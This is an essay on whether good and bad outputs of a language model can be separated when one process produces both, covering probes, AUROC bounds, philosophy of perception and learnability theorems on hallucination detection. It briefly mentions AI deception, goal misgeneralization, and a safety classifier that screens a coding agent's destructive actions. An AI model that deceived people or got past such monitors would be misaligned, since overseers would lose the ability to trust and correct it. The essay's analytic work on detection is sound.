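# When a Shared Generating Mechanism Does and Does Not Rule Out Separating Good Outputs from Bad

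## The argument from a shared mechanism

The shared-mechanism argument is that because an artificial intelligence (AI) system's good and bad outputs come from one process, nobody can tell the good outputs from the bad. People make this argument most often about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these generate false sentences by the same steps as true ones. If the inference is valid, the tools researchers build to flag doubtful answers cannot work.

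Separation means telling good outputs from bad ones better than chance, using a stated signal. The signal is whatever the checker can observe: the text of the answer, numbers from inside the model, several answers to the same question, or facts from an outside source.

The argument appears in discussions of hallucination, deception and misgeneralization. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. In the summer of 2023, a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 over a brief that a lawyer had drafted with ChatGPT and that cited more than six nonexistent cases, according to the 2024 *Scientific American* article *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. Deception is output meant to cause a false belief, from a system that represents the truth. AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that the capacity for deception grows out of the general reasoning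 that makes a system useful. Misgeneralization occurs when a system that seemed to behave correctly in training competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. For example, a delivery robot meant to reach the depot might learn to follow a painted line instead, and it would seem to work until someone repainted the floor and the line no longer led there.

### How a language model produces an answer

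A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for each token in the answer. Training adjusts the model's internal weights, often billions of numbers, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a huge body of writing. Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the result to Scientific American as very advanced autocomplete, built to produce an answer even on topics missing from the training data. Newer models decline to answer more often, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and the model generates it in the same way.

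Between the text and the probabilities lies a long calculation. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list at each position in the light of the lists at earlier positions. The list at a given layer and position is a hidden state. From the last hidden state the model computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into output probabilities:

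pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.2 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to everything else. Over many runs, it will answer correctly about 70% of the time and say "Sydney" about 20% of the time. Every hidden state before the token is sampled is identical in the right and wrong runs, which makes this a very clear case of a shared mechanism. But the probability of the sampled token differs, 0.7 for "Canberra" and 0.2 for "Sydney", so a checker who can see it has some evidence about whether the answer is right. That evidence can be misleading, because a model that had learned a popular mistake might give 0.7 to "Sydney".

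### Probes and AUROC

Hidden states are unreadable to a person, so researchers train a second, much smaller program to read them. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes a hidden state and returns a score for some property, such as whether the answer is false. To build one, researchers collect hidden states from many answers, check each answer against known facts, and label it true or false. They then fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that

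score = σ(w · h + b)

comes out high for false answers and low for true ones. Here h is the hidden state, w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The test that counts uses answers that played no part in the fitting. A probe only reads the model's numbers and leaves its behavior alone.

The usual metric for a probe, or for any other score of suspicion, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

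Suppose three false answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four true answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve pairs of one false and one true answer. The false answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four true ones, and the false answers at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three, all but the one at 0.7. The false answer scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

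An AUROC of 0.5 shows only that one particular score does no better than chance on one particular set of answers. A different score might still do well on the same set. A respectable AUROC can also go with many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and a cutoff catches 80% of the false answers while also flagging 20% of the true ones. The checker flags 40 false answers and 190 true ones, so only about 17% of the flagged answers are false. That is higher than the original rate of 5%, so the checker does separate the answers to some extent, but not well enough to solve the problem.

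### The argument about hallucination

The strongest version of the argument goes roughly as follows. Initial training rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the sentence is true. (Later stages of training do reward correct answers on some tasks, which weakens this step a little.) No component of the model is dedicated to producing falsehoods or certifying truths. A false sentence therefore comes from the same layers, weights and kind of random draw as a true one, and in the same fluent style. Any mark that a checker might look for would have to come from that process, which leaves its marks on true and false sentences alike.

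People who accept that a single process produces both good and bad outputs have drawn different conclusions from it, and they often shift between them. The mildest is that errors are not a distinct kind of output. A stronger one is that errors cannot be detected, and another is that they cannot be removed without losing successes. None of these follows automatically from the others. An archer's hits and misses come from the same bow and arm, yet anyone can see which arrows missed. Better training data might reduce the number of false statements a model makes even if nobody could identify any of them.

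The best-known statement comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said of large language models (LLMs) in December 2023 that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison 2023). He described LLMs as dream machines in which a prompt starts a dream and the model's hazy recollection of its training documents shapes it. The result is usually useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it strays into factual error. This is the mildest conclusion, that errors are not a distinct kind of output, and it seems accurate as a description of the sampling procedure. It does not imply that errors escape detection. If anything, it depends on people detecting them, since someone has to notice a factual error before calling it a hallucination.

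Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, goes much further in *Humans versus Machines*, which he wrote to oppose the habit of excusing the models' mistakes by comparing them with human ones. He argues that people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think something through, whereas everything a language model says, true or false, "comes from the same process" of reconstructing which words are likely in a context. He adds that the models do not know truth from falsehood, have no reliable process of reasoning, and cannot check their own work.

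That claim is about whether the model itself can detect the error; a person with an encyclopedia still could. Marcus may mean that a model doesn't use any difference between true and false when it picks the next token, or that no such difference exists anywhere in its hidden states. The second reading is stronger, and a probe can test it. The first could be true even if a probe succeeded, because a model's hidden states might contain a usable signal of the error while the model still writes the false sentence.

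Marcus states that even perfect training data would leave some errors, because the process these models use to generalize to new cases also creates hallucinations. As a remedy, Marcus proposes a differently structured AI in which facts are basic building blocks, so the conclusion applies only to the present design.

Many others go straight to the conclusion that hallucinations can't be removed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who told the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable." Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes hallucinations as a foundational feature of generative AI and reports that some researchers say nobody will ever fully fix them. That claim still allows the error rate to fall a long way, and it doesn't imply that removing each error means losing a correct answer. In 2024 the lowest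 hallucination rates on a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara were around 3 to 5 percent, and other models had higher rates. All of those models produced text token by token, so that shared process can't have determined the number of errors.

Several of the researchers who spoke to Scientific American held that errors are both inevitable and detectable. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said that all computer-generated creativity is hallucination to some extent, which is close to Karpathy's view, and that no one can guarantee the truth of what a model generates. Kambhampati advised putting the models into a larger system with verifiers, either people or other programs. Amr Awadallah, Vectara's chief executive, attributed the errors to compression. A model trains on far more text than it can store, and it fills in the blanks when it cannot reproduce something exactly.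 Awadallah was also building a hallucination detector, and hoped to pair it with an automated editor that would correct mistakes before a user saw them. The two views are consistent, since a detector is useful precisely because the generator will always make some mistakes.

### Mach, and the engineers who borrowed from Mach

The idea is much older than language models. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach wrote in *Knowledge and Error* (1905) that knowledge and error come from the same mental sources and that "only success can tell the one from the other". This wording is accurate, though the remark is widely quoted secondhand. *Ernst Mach*, the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry by Pietro Gori and Guzzardi, quotes it from page 84 of the 1976 English translation. Vladimir Lenin quoted the clause about success from the second German edition while attacking Mach's philosophy in *The Criterion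 of Practice in the Theory of Knowledge*.

In his own laboratory work, Mach watched spinning discs with black and white sectors and saw light and dark bands where the gray should have changed smoothly. Gori and Guzzardi recount that he attributed the bands to the normal working of the retina, where each point responds relative to its surroundings and so exaggerates contrast, rather than to an error of judgment, the usual explanation for such effects. The same process makes real edges stand out and produces bands that aren't there. A viewer can't tell the two apart by looking harder, but could do so with a light meter, which would detect no band.

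So Mach accepted that errors are not a distinct kind of mental product, but he thought they could be detected by success, by which he meant whether a judgment stands up when tested. He also did not think error was permanent. Gori and Guzzardi describe his view of science as gradual adaptation, in which inquirers discard ideas that clash with the facts, though thought never fits every future fact perfectly. The word "only" in his remark is contentious because it implies that a checker must always wait for the outcome. A checker can instead learn from past successes and failures which signs tend to come before failure, as when researchers train a probe on labeled answers.

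A century later, the remark became a slogan in safety engineering. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel quoted Mach in *The ETTO Principle*, in a passage transcribed by mamund (2014), and extended the thought from individuals to organizations, saying that success and failure have the same origins and differ only in outcome. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from the body that coordinates European air traffic, takes the same view. It contrasts two ways of thinking about accidents. Under "Safety-I", a system works in one mode and malfunctions in another, and investigators look for the malfunction. Under "Safety-II", things "happen in the same way, regardless of the outcome". Controllers and pilots constantly adjust their work to fit conditions, and those adjustments account for both the 9,999 operations that go well and the one in 10,000 that does not.

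EUROCONTROL also makes a version of the claim about removal, arguing that suppressing all variability would suppress the adjustments that make the work succeed. It holds that only trivial activity would be possible without them. On detection, its position is nearly the opposite of the shared-mechanism argument, since it recommends studying ordinary work to learn when variability becomes hard to monitor or control. A related text, *Principle 10. Equivalence*, calls success and failure equivalent because both emerge from ordinary work, but adds that the particular circumstances and their interactions differ. Those circumstances are often observable in advance. The white paper accepts the division into working and failing for purely technological components, and grants that most adverse events are simple enough for the older methods, so anyone who extends the slogan to AI needs a separate reason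 to think it applies.

In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejected Hollnagel's reasoning because she thinks it confuses the cause of a particular accident, such as a brake fluid leak, with a general model of how accidents happen. Safety engineers already use a single general model and still find the causes of particular accidents. The same point applies fairly directly to language models. A model produces every sentence by sampling likely tokens, but a particular false sentence may still have its own cause, perhaps a gap in the training data, a misleading question or an unlucky draw, and different causes may leave different traces.

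Leveson also doubts that good outcomes are much of a guide. Even when nothing bad happens, an accident might have followed under slightly different circumstances, much as a model's lucky guess counts as a success. Engineers instead define hazards, the states that can lead to a loss, and watch for those. If a valve left open after maintenance is dangerous, an inspector can check the valve without knowing how maintenance crews work, even if careful and careless crews follow the same routine. The inspector would be unable to tell a dangerous valve from a safe one only if the two matched in every way the inspector could check, and a shared routine does not make them match.

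## What must be added to make the argument valid

Written out in steps, the shared-mechanism argument looks like this:

1. One process produces all of a system's outputs, good and bad.
2. Every signal the checker has comes from that process.
3. So the signal looks the same on good outputs as on bad ones.
4. So nobody can separate the good outputs from the bad.

Step 4 follows from step 3, but step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. A process works like a mathematical function, and one function passes through different intermediate values when it receives different inputs. Suppose a child adds two-digit numbers by adding up each column and never carrying. The child gets 12 + 34 right, with 46, and 18 + 34 wrong, with 42 instead of 52. Every answer comes from the same rule, and the child applies it without a slip. Yet an adult can pick out all the wrong answers by looking for sums in which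 a column adds up to ten or more, without working out a single correct answer. (Someone who saw only the answers, 46 and 42, would have nothing to go on.)

A language model is in the same position. Its weights are the same for every question, but its hidden states vary with the text it is processing. Only measurement can show whether that variation correlates with truth, since the shared weights have no bearing on it.

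### The same-signal premise

The missing step is the same-signal premise: good and bad outputs look alike in every signal the checker has. More exactly, for every value s that the signal can take,

P(s | bad) = P(s | good)

where P(s | bad) is the share of bad outputs on which the checker observes s. An equivalent way to put it is that seeing the signal never changes the chance that an output is bad. If 20% of all answers are false, then 20% are false among the answers with any particular value of the signal.

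With this premise the argument is valid. A detector is a rule that turns the signal into a score of suspicion. If the signal has the same distribution on good and bad outputs, so does any score computed from it. The scores of a randomly chosen bad output and a randomly chosen good output are then two independent draws from the same distribution, so the bad output is as likely to score higher as to score lower. Since the AUROC is the probability that the bad output scores higher, with ties counted as half, it is 0.5 for every possible detector.

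However, the proof never uses step 1. If two unrelated processes produced matching signals, their outputs would be just as hard to separate, and mathematicians have studied such cases. A shared mechanism is therefore at most a reason to believe the same-signal premise. Anyone who relies on a shared mechanism has to name a signal and explain why good and bad outputs should match in it.

The premise is also very strict, since a small difference at any value of the signal makes it false. People who make the shared-mechanism argument probably mean something like "no detector will be good enough to be worth using", not that no detector could beat chance by even one percentage point. The weaker claim about usefulness only requires the premise to be nearly true.

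### How much a near match limits a detector

Suppose the checker flags an output when its signal takes certain values. The total variation distance, T, is the largest gap between the share of bad outputs flagged and the share of good outputs flagged that any choice of those values can produce. T is 0 when the signal has the same distribution on good and bad outputs, which is the same-signal premise, and 1 when no value of the signal occurs on both.

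Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use T to study whether software can tell AI-written text from human writing. They credit the limit that T sets on AUROC to earlier work by Sadasivan and colleagues. The mathematics holds for any two groups, so false and true answers can replace machine and human text.

A score with a cutoff is just one way of choosing which values to flag. Let x be the share of good outputs that score above the cutoff. By the definition of T, the share of bad outputs above the cutoff is at most x + T, and no share can exceed 1:

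share of bad outputs flagged ≤ min(x + T, 1)

Moving the cutoff takes x from 0 to 1 and traces a curve, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. It can't be larger than the area under the right-hand side, which climbs from T to 1 while x goes from 0 to 1 − T and then stays flat at 1. The climbing stretch has width 1 − T and average height (1 + T)/2, so its area is (1 − T²)/2. The flat stretch has area T. Adding the two gives

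AUROC ≤ 1/2 + T − T²/2

The best detector's AUROC also has a lower bound of 1/2 + T/2, because a yes-or-no flag on the best choice of values achieves it.

| T | The best detector's AUROC is at least | No detector's AUROC exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.755 |

So a near match limits every detector, and showing that T was 0.1 for every signal available to a checker would establish most of the shared-mechanism argument's conclusion. But any T above zero allows some separation. The best possible detector always reaches the largest gap at one cutoff, but the area under its whole curve can be smaller than the upper limit, so Chakraborty and colleagues are not quite right when they write that it always reaches that limit.

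"On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection" mainly examines how to get around the limit by collecting more text. A bot writes every post on its social media account, so a checker can pool the posts. If the posts are independent, T, the total variation distance between the good and bad distributions, approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows. For example, if a flag appears on 55% of bad outputs and 45% of good ones, T is 0.1 for a single output. Pooling a hundred independent outputs from the same source raises T to about 0.68 and the limit on AUROC to about 0.95.

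Factual errors are harder to catch by asking a model the same question repeatedly, because its answers are not independent evidence about whether the first was true. A model that has learned a popular mistake will mostly repeat it, so the hundredth repetition adds almost no evidence.

### A rule that never changes

Suppose a system answers every question about where someone was born by giving the place it associates most strongly with the person's name. It gets 45 of 50 questions about familiar people right. The five errors involve people like Freddie Mercury, who was born in Zanzibar but whose name the system associates far more strongly with London. For unfamiliar people it has only weak associations, and it gets 5 of 50 questions right.

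The checker's score depends only on whether the person is familiar to the system, and answers about unfamiliar people are rated more suspect. Pairing each of the 50 wrong answers with each of the 50 right ones gives 2,500 pairs. In 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them, the wrong answer is about an unfamiliar person and the right one about a familiar person, so the wrong answer ranks as more suspect. In 450 pairs, both people are familiar or both are unfamiliar, and these ties count as half, or 225. In the remaining 25 pairs, the right answer ranks as more suspect. The AUROC is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.9.

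The 50 familiar people all have the same signal value, so within this group every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

The system followed the same rule for all 100 questions. Across the full set, 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones concern unfamiliar people, so T is 0.8 and the same-signal premise is false. (The upper limit for that T is 0.98, which a yes-or-no signal can't reach.) Among the questions about familiar people, T is 0 and the premise is true. Testing the system only on celebrities would therefore seem to confirm the shared-mechanism argument, while testing it on a mixed set of names would seem to refute it.

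Familiarity separates good outputs from bad even though it sorts questions rather than answers. It doesn't help someone choose between two answers about the same person, but it is useful to a reader who has one answer and wants to know how far to trust it. A different signal might do better among the familiar people. If Zanzibar were a close second to London in the system's associations, a checker who could see the runner-up might catch the error about Mercury.

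### What the checker can see

Processing a signal can lose information about which outputs are bad, but it can't add any. If a checker computes a new signal from an old one, T cannot go up, even if the computation mixes in random noise. Any way of flagging outputs based on the new signal is also a way of flagging them based on the old one, so whatever gap it produces was already available.

This puts the possible checkers in an order. The first has only the text of the answer, the second also has the model's hidden states, and the third has both of these and an encyclopedia. Each has everything the previous one has, so T can only stay the same or rise from one to the next. The word "London" looks the same in a true answer and a false one, but the hidden states behind it contain thousands of numbers, which the model's last step reduces to a single token, so much information can be lost. Hidden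 states may therefore separate answers that read alike, and researchers have measured such gaps between text and hidden states. Outside facts may also separate answers with identical hidden states.

The order holds only if each checker keeps the information the previous one had. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, the hidden state just before the word is drawn cannot by itself separate the right answer from the wrong one, because it is the same whether the model goes on to say "Canberra" or "Sydney". A checker that reads hidden states also needs either the answer or the states the model computes after the drawn word becomes part of its input.

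T describes the best conceivable detector, so a high T means only that a good detector exists in principle. That detector may be very hard to find, just as a person without the key can't read an encrypted letter even though it contains everything the original did.

Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, discusses an example from diffusion models, which produce images and other data by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts the finished result. Aithal and colleagues measured how much that prediction varied from step to step in small diffusion models trained on artificial data. Discarding samples with unusually high variance removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept the vast majority of the other samples. One network had denoised all the samples, but the hallucinations could be identified from the path each sample took, which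 isn't visible in the finished output.

Rathkopf thinks this solution is too conservative for science, because Aithal and colleagues defined a hallucination as a sample that is very unlikely under the training data. In research, an unusual sample might be a mistake or a discovery. On Rathkopf's definition, a hallucination must misrepresent the thing under study, and whether an output does so depends on facts outside both the model and its training data. Scientists who use AlphaFold to predict protein shapes, or SEEDS to generate weather forecasts, already know a good deal about proteins and weather. They build that knowledge into the workflow around the model and use it to filter out or qualify suspect outputs. Rathkopf accepts that hallucinations come from the model's generative activity and that no improvement in design will eliminate them. This grants the first step of the shared-mechanism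 argument, but Rathkopf still rejects the conclusion for fields where enough is already known about the subject.

### The defender's best case

The shared-mechanism argument is strongest for truth, because truth depends on the world. Suppose a town's new mayor takes office on Tuesday. On Monday and again on Wednesday, someone asks a language model, in the same words, who the mayor is. The weights haven't changed and the model has no access to the news, so every hidden state and output probability before the answer is the same on both days. If the model names the old mayor both times, the answer is true on Monday and false on Wednesday. No probe can separate the two, because its inputs would be identical.

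Reynolds (2026) explains in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a trained model can inherit the effects of a great deal of past checking. People measured things, argued about them and corrected the record, and the text the model learns from carries the results. After training, however, a new change in the world can't affect the output unless someone provides a path for it, such as a search tool or a sensor.

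This is right, but only for a checker confined to the model's internals. Anyone with a newspaper can separate Monday's answer from Wednesday's, so step 2 of the argument is false for them. Even without a newspaper, the same-signal premise has to hold across the whole set of answers, not just for one pair. A model's hidden states may well encode that a question is about a current officeholder, and answers about officeholders go out of date more often than answers about chemical elements. Reynolds predicts that fluent errors will be common for recent events, obscure sources, local observations and fine-grained quantities, and rarer where a large and stable body of text covers the subject. If that is correct, the topic of a question carries some information about whether the answer is true. T would be zero only if answers were false at the same rate for every hidden state the model can be in.

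The defender does keep something: some errors will get past every internal checker, no matter how good probes become.

Outside facts don't always help either. A search tool with an old index will return the former mayor's name, and a second model with the same training data may repeat the first one's mistake. Reynolds therefore distinguishes between a checker that is separate from the generator and one whose errors are independent of the generator's. In Anthropic's coding agent, for instance, a separate classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those it flags as destructive or irreversible. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository is public, but according to Reynolds nobody measured whether this made its errors less like the agent's. To find out, researchers would have to run both on the same cases and count how often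 the classifier fails when the agent has failed.

### What counts as one mechanism

Step 1 has its own problem, because "one process" can mean almost anything. The same problem arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) ask what the process is supposed to be. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The particular chain of events in her eyes and brain that caused the belief happened only once, so it has no track record. Only a type of process can be reliable, and the chain belongs to endlessly many types, including forming a belief by sight, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window).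 These types differ widely in how often they lead to the truth.

Everyday categories don't pick out the right type of process. A hasty glance is enough to show that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has, yet both beliefs come from hasty glances. Scientific categories don't pick out the right type either, since the same event in someone's head is an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process. Conee and Feldman require any solution to be principled, to give believable verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and to preserve the idea that reliability is what matters. They consider the prospects "worse than bleak". Bishop replied that some version of the problem afflicts every plausible theory of justification, and an overview on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, treats it as unsolved.

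A language model's answer belongs to many types in the same way. It is a case of sampling tokens and of answering a question about a birthplace. It may also be a case of recalling a fact that appeared thousands of times in training, or of filling in a likely town for a name that appeared twice. Under the broadest description, one process produces all of the model's outputs, but its hidden states vary so much that there is no reason to expect matching signals. A very narrow description, such as "reaching exactly this hidden state", guarantees a match in that state, but then true and false answers rarely share a process, apart from cases like the mayor or an unlucky draw. The shared-mechanism argument needs a description broad enough to cover most good and bad outputs and narrow enough to determine the signal, and its defenders haven't offered one.

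A checker can use any observable type, provided that accuracy differs from one type to another. This makes the checker's task easier than that of a reliabilist, who has to find the one type that determines whether a belief is justified. In the birthplace example, the type "gives its strongest association" is right 50% of the time, "gives its strongest association to a familiar name" 90%, and "gives its strongest association to an unfamiliar name" 10%. All three descriptions are correct, and the last two help the checker separate right answers from wrong ones.

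The choice of type has to be constrained, since "process that led to a true answer" is also a type. Conee and Feldman compare such choices to explaining horse races by saying that the "suitable type" of horse wins, then deciding after the race which horses were suitable. A checker avoids this problem by choosing the signal in advance and testing it on new answers. Reynolds suggests that reliabilists do something similar by describing a system in terms of the routes through which facts can reach and correct it, and keeping that description only if it predicts performance on new tasks. A system that answers medical questions well by looking up guidelines might do badly on questions that require measuring a patient, and the description "answers medical questions reliably" would hide the difference.

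### The argument from hallucination in the philosophy of perception

Philosophers of perception have long argued over a related inference about human, rather than machine, hallucinations. *The Problem of Perception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) presents it roughly as follows. Someone who sees a snow-covered churchyard could instead have a hallucination that seemed exactly the same to them, with no churchyard there. A person who hallucinates is not directly presented with any ordinary object. The same account must apply to hallucinating and to seeing. So people are never directly presented with ordinary objects, even when they see perfectly well.

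Most of the dispute is about the claim that the same account must apply to both. Howard Robinson defended this claim. In theory, one could produce a matching hallucination by triggering the same brain processes that occur when someone sees the churchyard. He argued that if the two experiences have the same immediate cause, they must be of the same kind.

Disjunctivists reject this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), they grant that people may be unable to tell a hallucination from a genuine perception by introspection, but they deny that the two have the same nature. J. M. Hinton, usually credited with first setting out the view clearly, took "I seem to see a flash of light" to mean only that either I see one or I am having the illusion of one, without implying a further event common to both cases. Many disjunctivists also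 hold that the churchyard is itself part of the experience of seeing it. If so, the brain process alone is not enough to produce that experience, and the same immediate cause can accompany different kinds of experience.

Their opponents have a better version of the causal argument. Even if seeing a churchyard requires a real one, hallucinating one seems to require only the brain process, which also occurs when someone sees a churchyard. So whatever goes on in the hallucination should also go on in seeing. M. G. F. Martin answers that the character of such a hallucination is nothing more than our inability to tell it from seeing by introspection. Many philosophers find that hard to accept.

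A related argument, which starts from illusions, also lacks a premise. When a white wall looks yellow, some philosophers conclude that the viewer is directly presented with something yellow, and therefore not with the wall. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, French and Walters pointed out in 2018 that this doesn't follow, since the viewer might be presented with both. The argument needs the assumption that being directly presented with one rules out being directly presented with the other.

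The comparison with AI has limits because the two arguments run in opposite directions. The usual argument for a common kind is an inference from experiences that a person can't tell apart to their being the same kind of thing, while the shared-mechanism argument is an inference from outputs being the same kind of thing to nobody being able to tell them apart. Disjunctivism could be true without refuting the second inference, but it does illustrate how things can differ in kind without producing different signals. A disjunctivist might say that the model's answer on Monday, when the mayor was still in office, differed in kind from the identical answer on Wednesday, but that difference wouldn't help a checker reading hidden states.

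Crispin Wright raised much the same complaint against John McDowell, who holds that a person who sees the churchyard has better grounds for belief than one who hallucinates it. Wright argued that a skeptic can grant that this may be so and still ask what entitles anyone to think they are seeing rather than hallucinating. Introspection can't answer that question, but it is only one source of evidence. A friend at the spot could say whether the churchyard was there without any theory of experience.

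## What the mathematical results prove

A theorem could make the shared-mechanism argument work by proving the same-signal premise for some signal. Published proofs that no algorithm can detect hallucinations, or that certain models must hallucinate, can be mistaken for such a theorem. These proofs rely on missing labels, missing data or limited memory, and none uses the fact that one process produces both true and false statements.

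### A game between a detector and an adversary

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an algorithm could, even in principle, detect that a language model hallucinates. It sets the problem up as a game that starts with a finite or infinite list of possible worlds. Each world is the set of statements that would be true in it. The paper calls these sets languages, after the older theory it builds on. An adversary secretly picks one world, K, as the real one, and also picks a set G, which represents everything the model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

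At each step, the adversary shows the detector one true statement. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but must eventually show every true statement. The detector may make finitely many checks of whether a particular statement belongs to G or to any world on the list. It then outputs a verdict, "hallucinates" or "does not hallucinate", and gets no feedback. The detector wins if all its verdicts are correct from some step onward. There is no deadline for reaching that step, and the detector doesn't have to identify it. A list of worlds allows detection if a single detector wins for every choice of K, G and order.

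In the paper's example, the statements are the positive integers and world i consists of the multiples of i. If the real world is world 2, the even numbers, then a model that outputs the multiples of 4 never hallucinates, because they are all even, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 hallucinates whenever it produces an odd number such as 3.

A detector can win on this list of worlds, contrary to what Karbasi and colleagues state. It can guess that the real world consists of the multiples of the smallest number shown so far. At step t, it outputs "hallucinates" if some number from 1 to t is in G but doesn't fit the guess. Suppose the adversary shows 6, 10, 8, 12 and 2. The guess is the multiples of 6 for the first four steps and the even numbers from step 5 onward. If G is the multiples of 4, the detector wrongly outputs "hallucinates" at step 4, because 4 isn't a multiple of 6, but its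 verdict is right from step 5 onward. If G is the multiples of 3, it correctly outputs "hallucinates" from step 3 onward, because 3 doesn't fit either guess. This method works for every world on the list, since the smallest number in world i is i and the adversary must eventually show it.

A different list does defeat every detector. Let one world contain all the positive integers and, for each i, another contain only the numbers from 1 to i. The model outputs every positive integer. The adversary shows 1 repeatedly until the detector outputs "hallucinates", then 2 until it does so again, then 3, and so on. If the adversary reaches some number i and the detector never outputs "hallucinates" again, the real world is the numbers from 1 to i, so the model hallucinates and the detector keeps missing it. Otherwise, the adversary eventually shows every positive integer, so the model doesn't hallucinate,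 yet the detector outputs "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

### Detection is as hard as identification

The main theorem is that a list of worlds allows detection if and only if it allows identification, a problem that E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. In identification, a learner sees the same stream of true statements and must eventually settle on the right world.

One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. At step t, the detector takes the identifier's current guess and checks the first t statements in a fixed ordering of all statements. If any of them is in G but not in the guessed world, it outputs "hallucinates". Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector never outputs "hallucinates" for a model whose statements are all in K, and it does so for any other model as soon as the check reaches one of that model's false statements.

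The other half turns a detector into an identifier. At step t, the identifier takes the first t worlds on the list and drops any that lack a statement already shown. This eventually removes every world listed before K that leaves out some truth, but it never removes a world that contains all of K plus other statements. So the identifier also runs the detector on each remaining world, as if that world were a model's output. The extra statements in a world larger than K are false in K, so the detector eventually outputs "hallucinates" for it. The identifier picks the first world on the list that passes both tests, and after enough steps that world is K.

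Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a list allows identification exactly when every world on it has a tell-tale, a finite set of that world's statements that no strictly smaller world on the list contains in full. In the multiples example, i is a tell-tale for world i, because any world that contains i contains all its multiples. In the list that defeats every detector, the world of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers fits inside the numbers from 1 to i for a large enough i.

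Very few lists meet Angluin's condition, and a list can fail it without containing any finite worlds. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) discusses the set of all integers alongside the same set with one number removed. If a number hasn't appeared yet, it might be the missing one, or the adversary might not have reached it. For some lists of this sort, a learner loses even if it may name two worlds at each step and only one needs to be right.

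### What labels change

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every list of worlds if the adversary must show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector checks whether each statement labeled false is in G. It outputs "does not hallucinate" until it finds one that is, and "hallucinates" from then on. If the model never hallucinates, G contains no false statements, so the detector is always correct. If the model does hallucinate, G contains a false statement, and the detector finds it when the adversary shows it with its label.

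Both theorems hold for any set G, so they don't depend on how the model produces its statements. Detection from true examples alone would be impossible even if a historian had written the true statements in G and a random number generator had produced the false ones. With labels, detection succeeds even if one network produced everything in G. The obstacle is the lack of labeled errors, and researchers have labeled errors when they train a probe.

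Giving the learner a trace of the computation behind each example can also make identification possible where the examples alone are not enough. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites this result from Peng, Saberi and Velegkas.

Neither theorem is a good guide to how well a practical detector would work. The impossibility result concerns perfect verdicts against an adversary, and a detector could fail that test while ranking most pairs of answers correctly. It also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, whereas a reader usually wants to know whether a particular answer is false. The detector in the possibility result recognizes only falsehoods that someone has already labeled, and it might take a very long time to receive the first one. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a reliable detector would need and whether it could cope with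 wrong labels.

### Facts that appear once

A separate group of theorems addresses why models hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered facts that follow no pattern, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody can work out such a fact from other facts, so a model has to guess if the fact wasn't in its training data.

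A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things actually occur in text. A calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once, assuming that the training data contain no errors, that there are far more plausible falsehoods than truths, and that there is no way to tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true.

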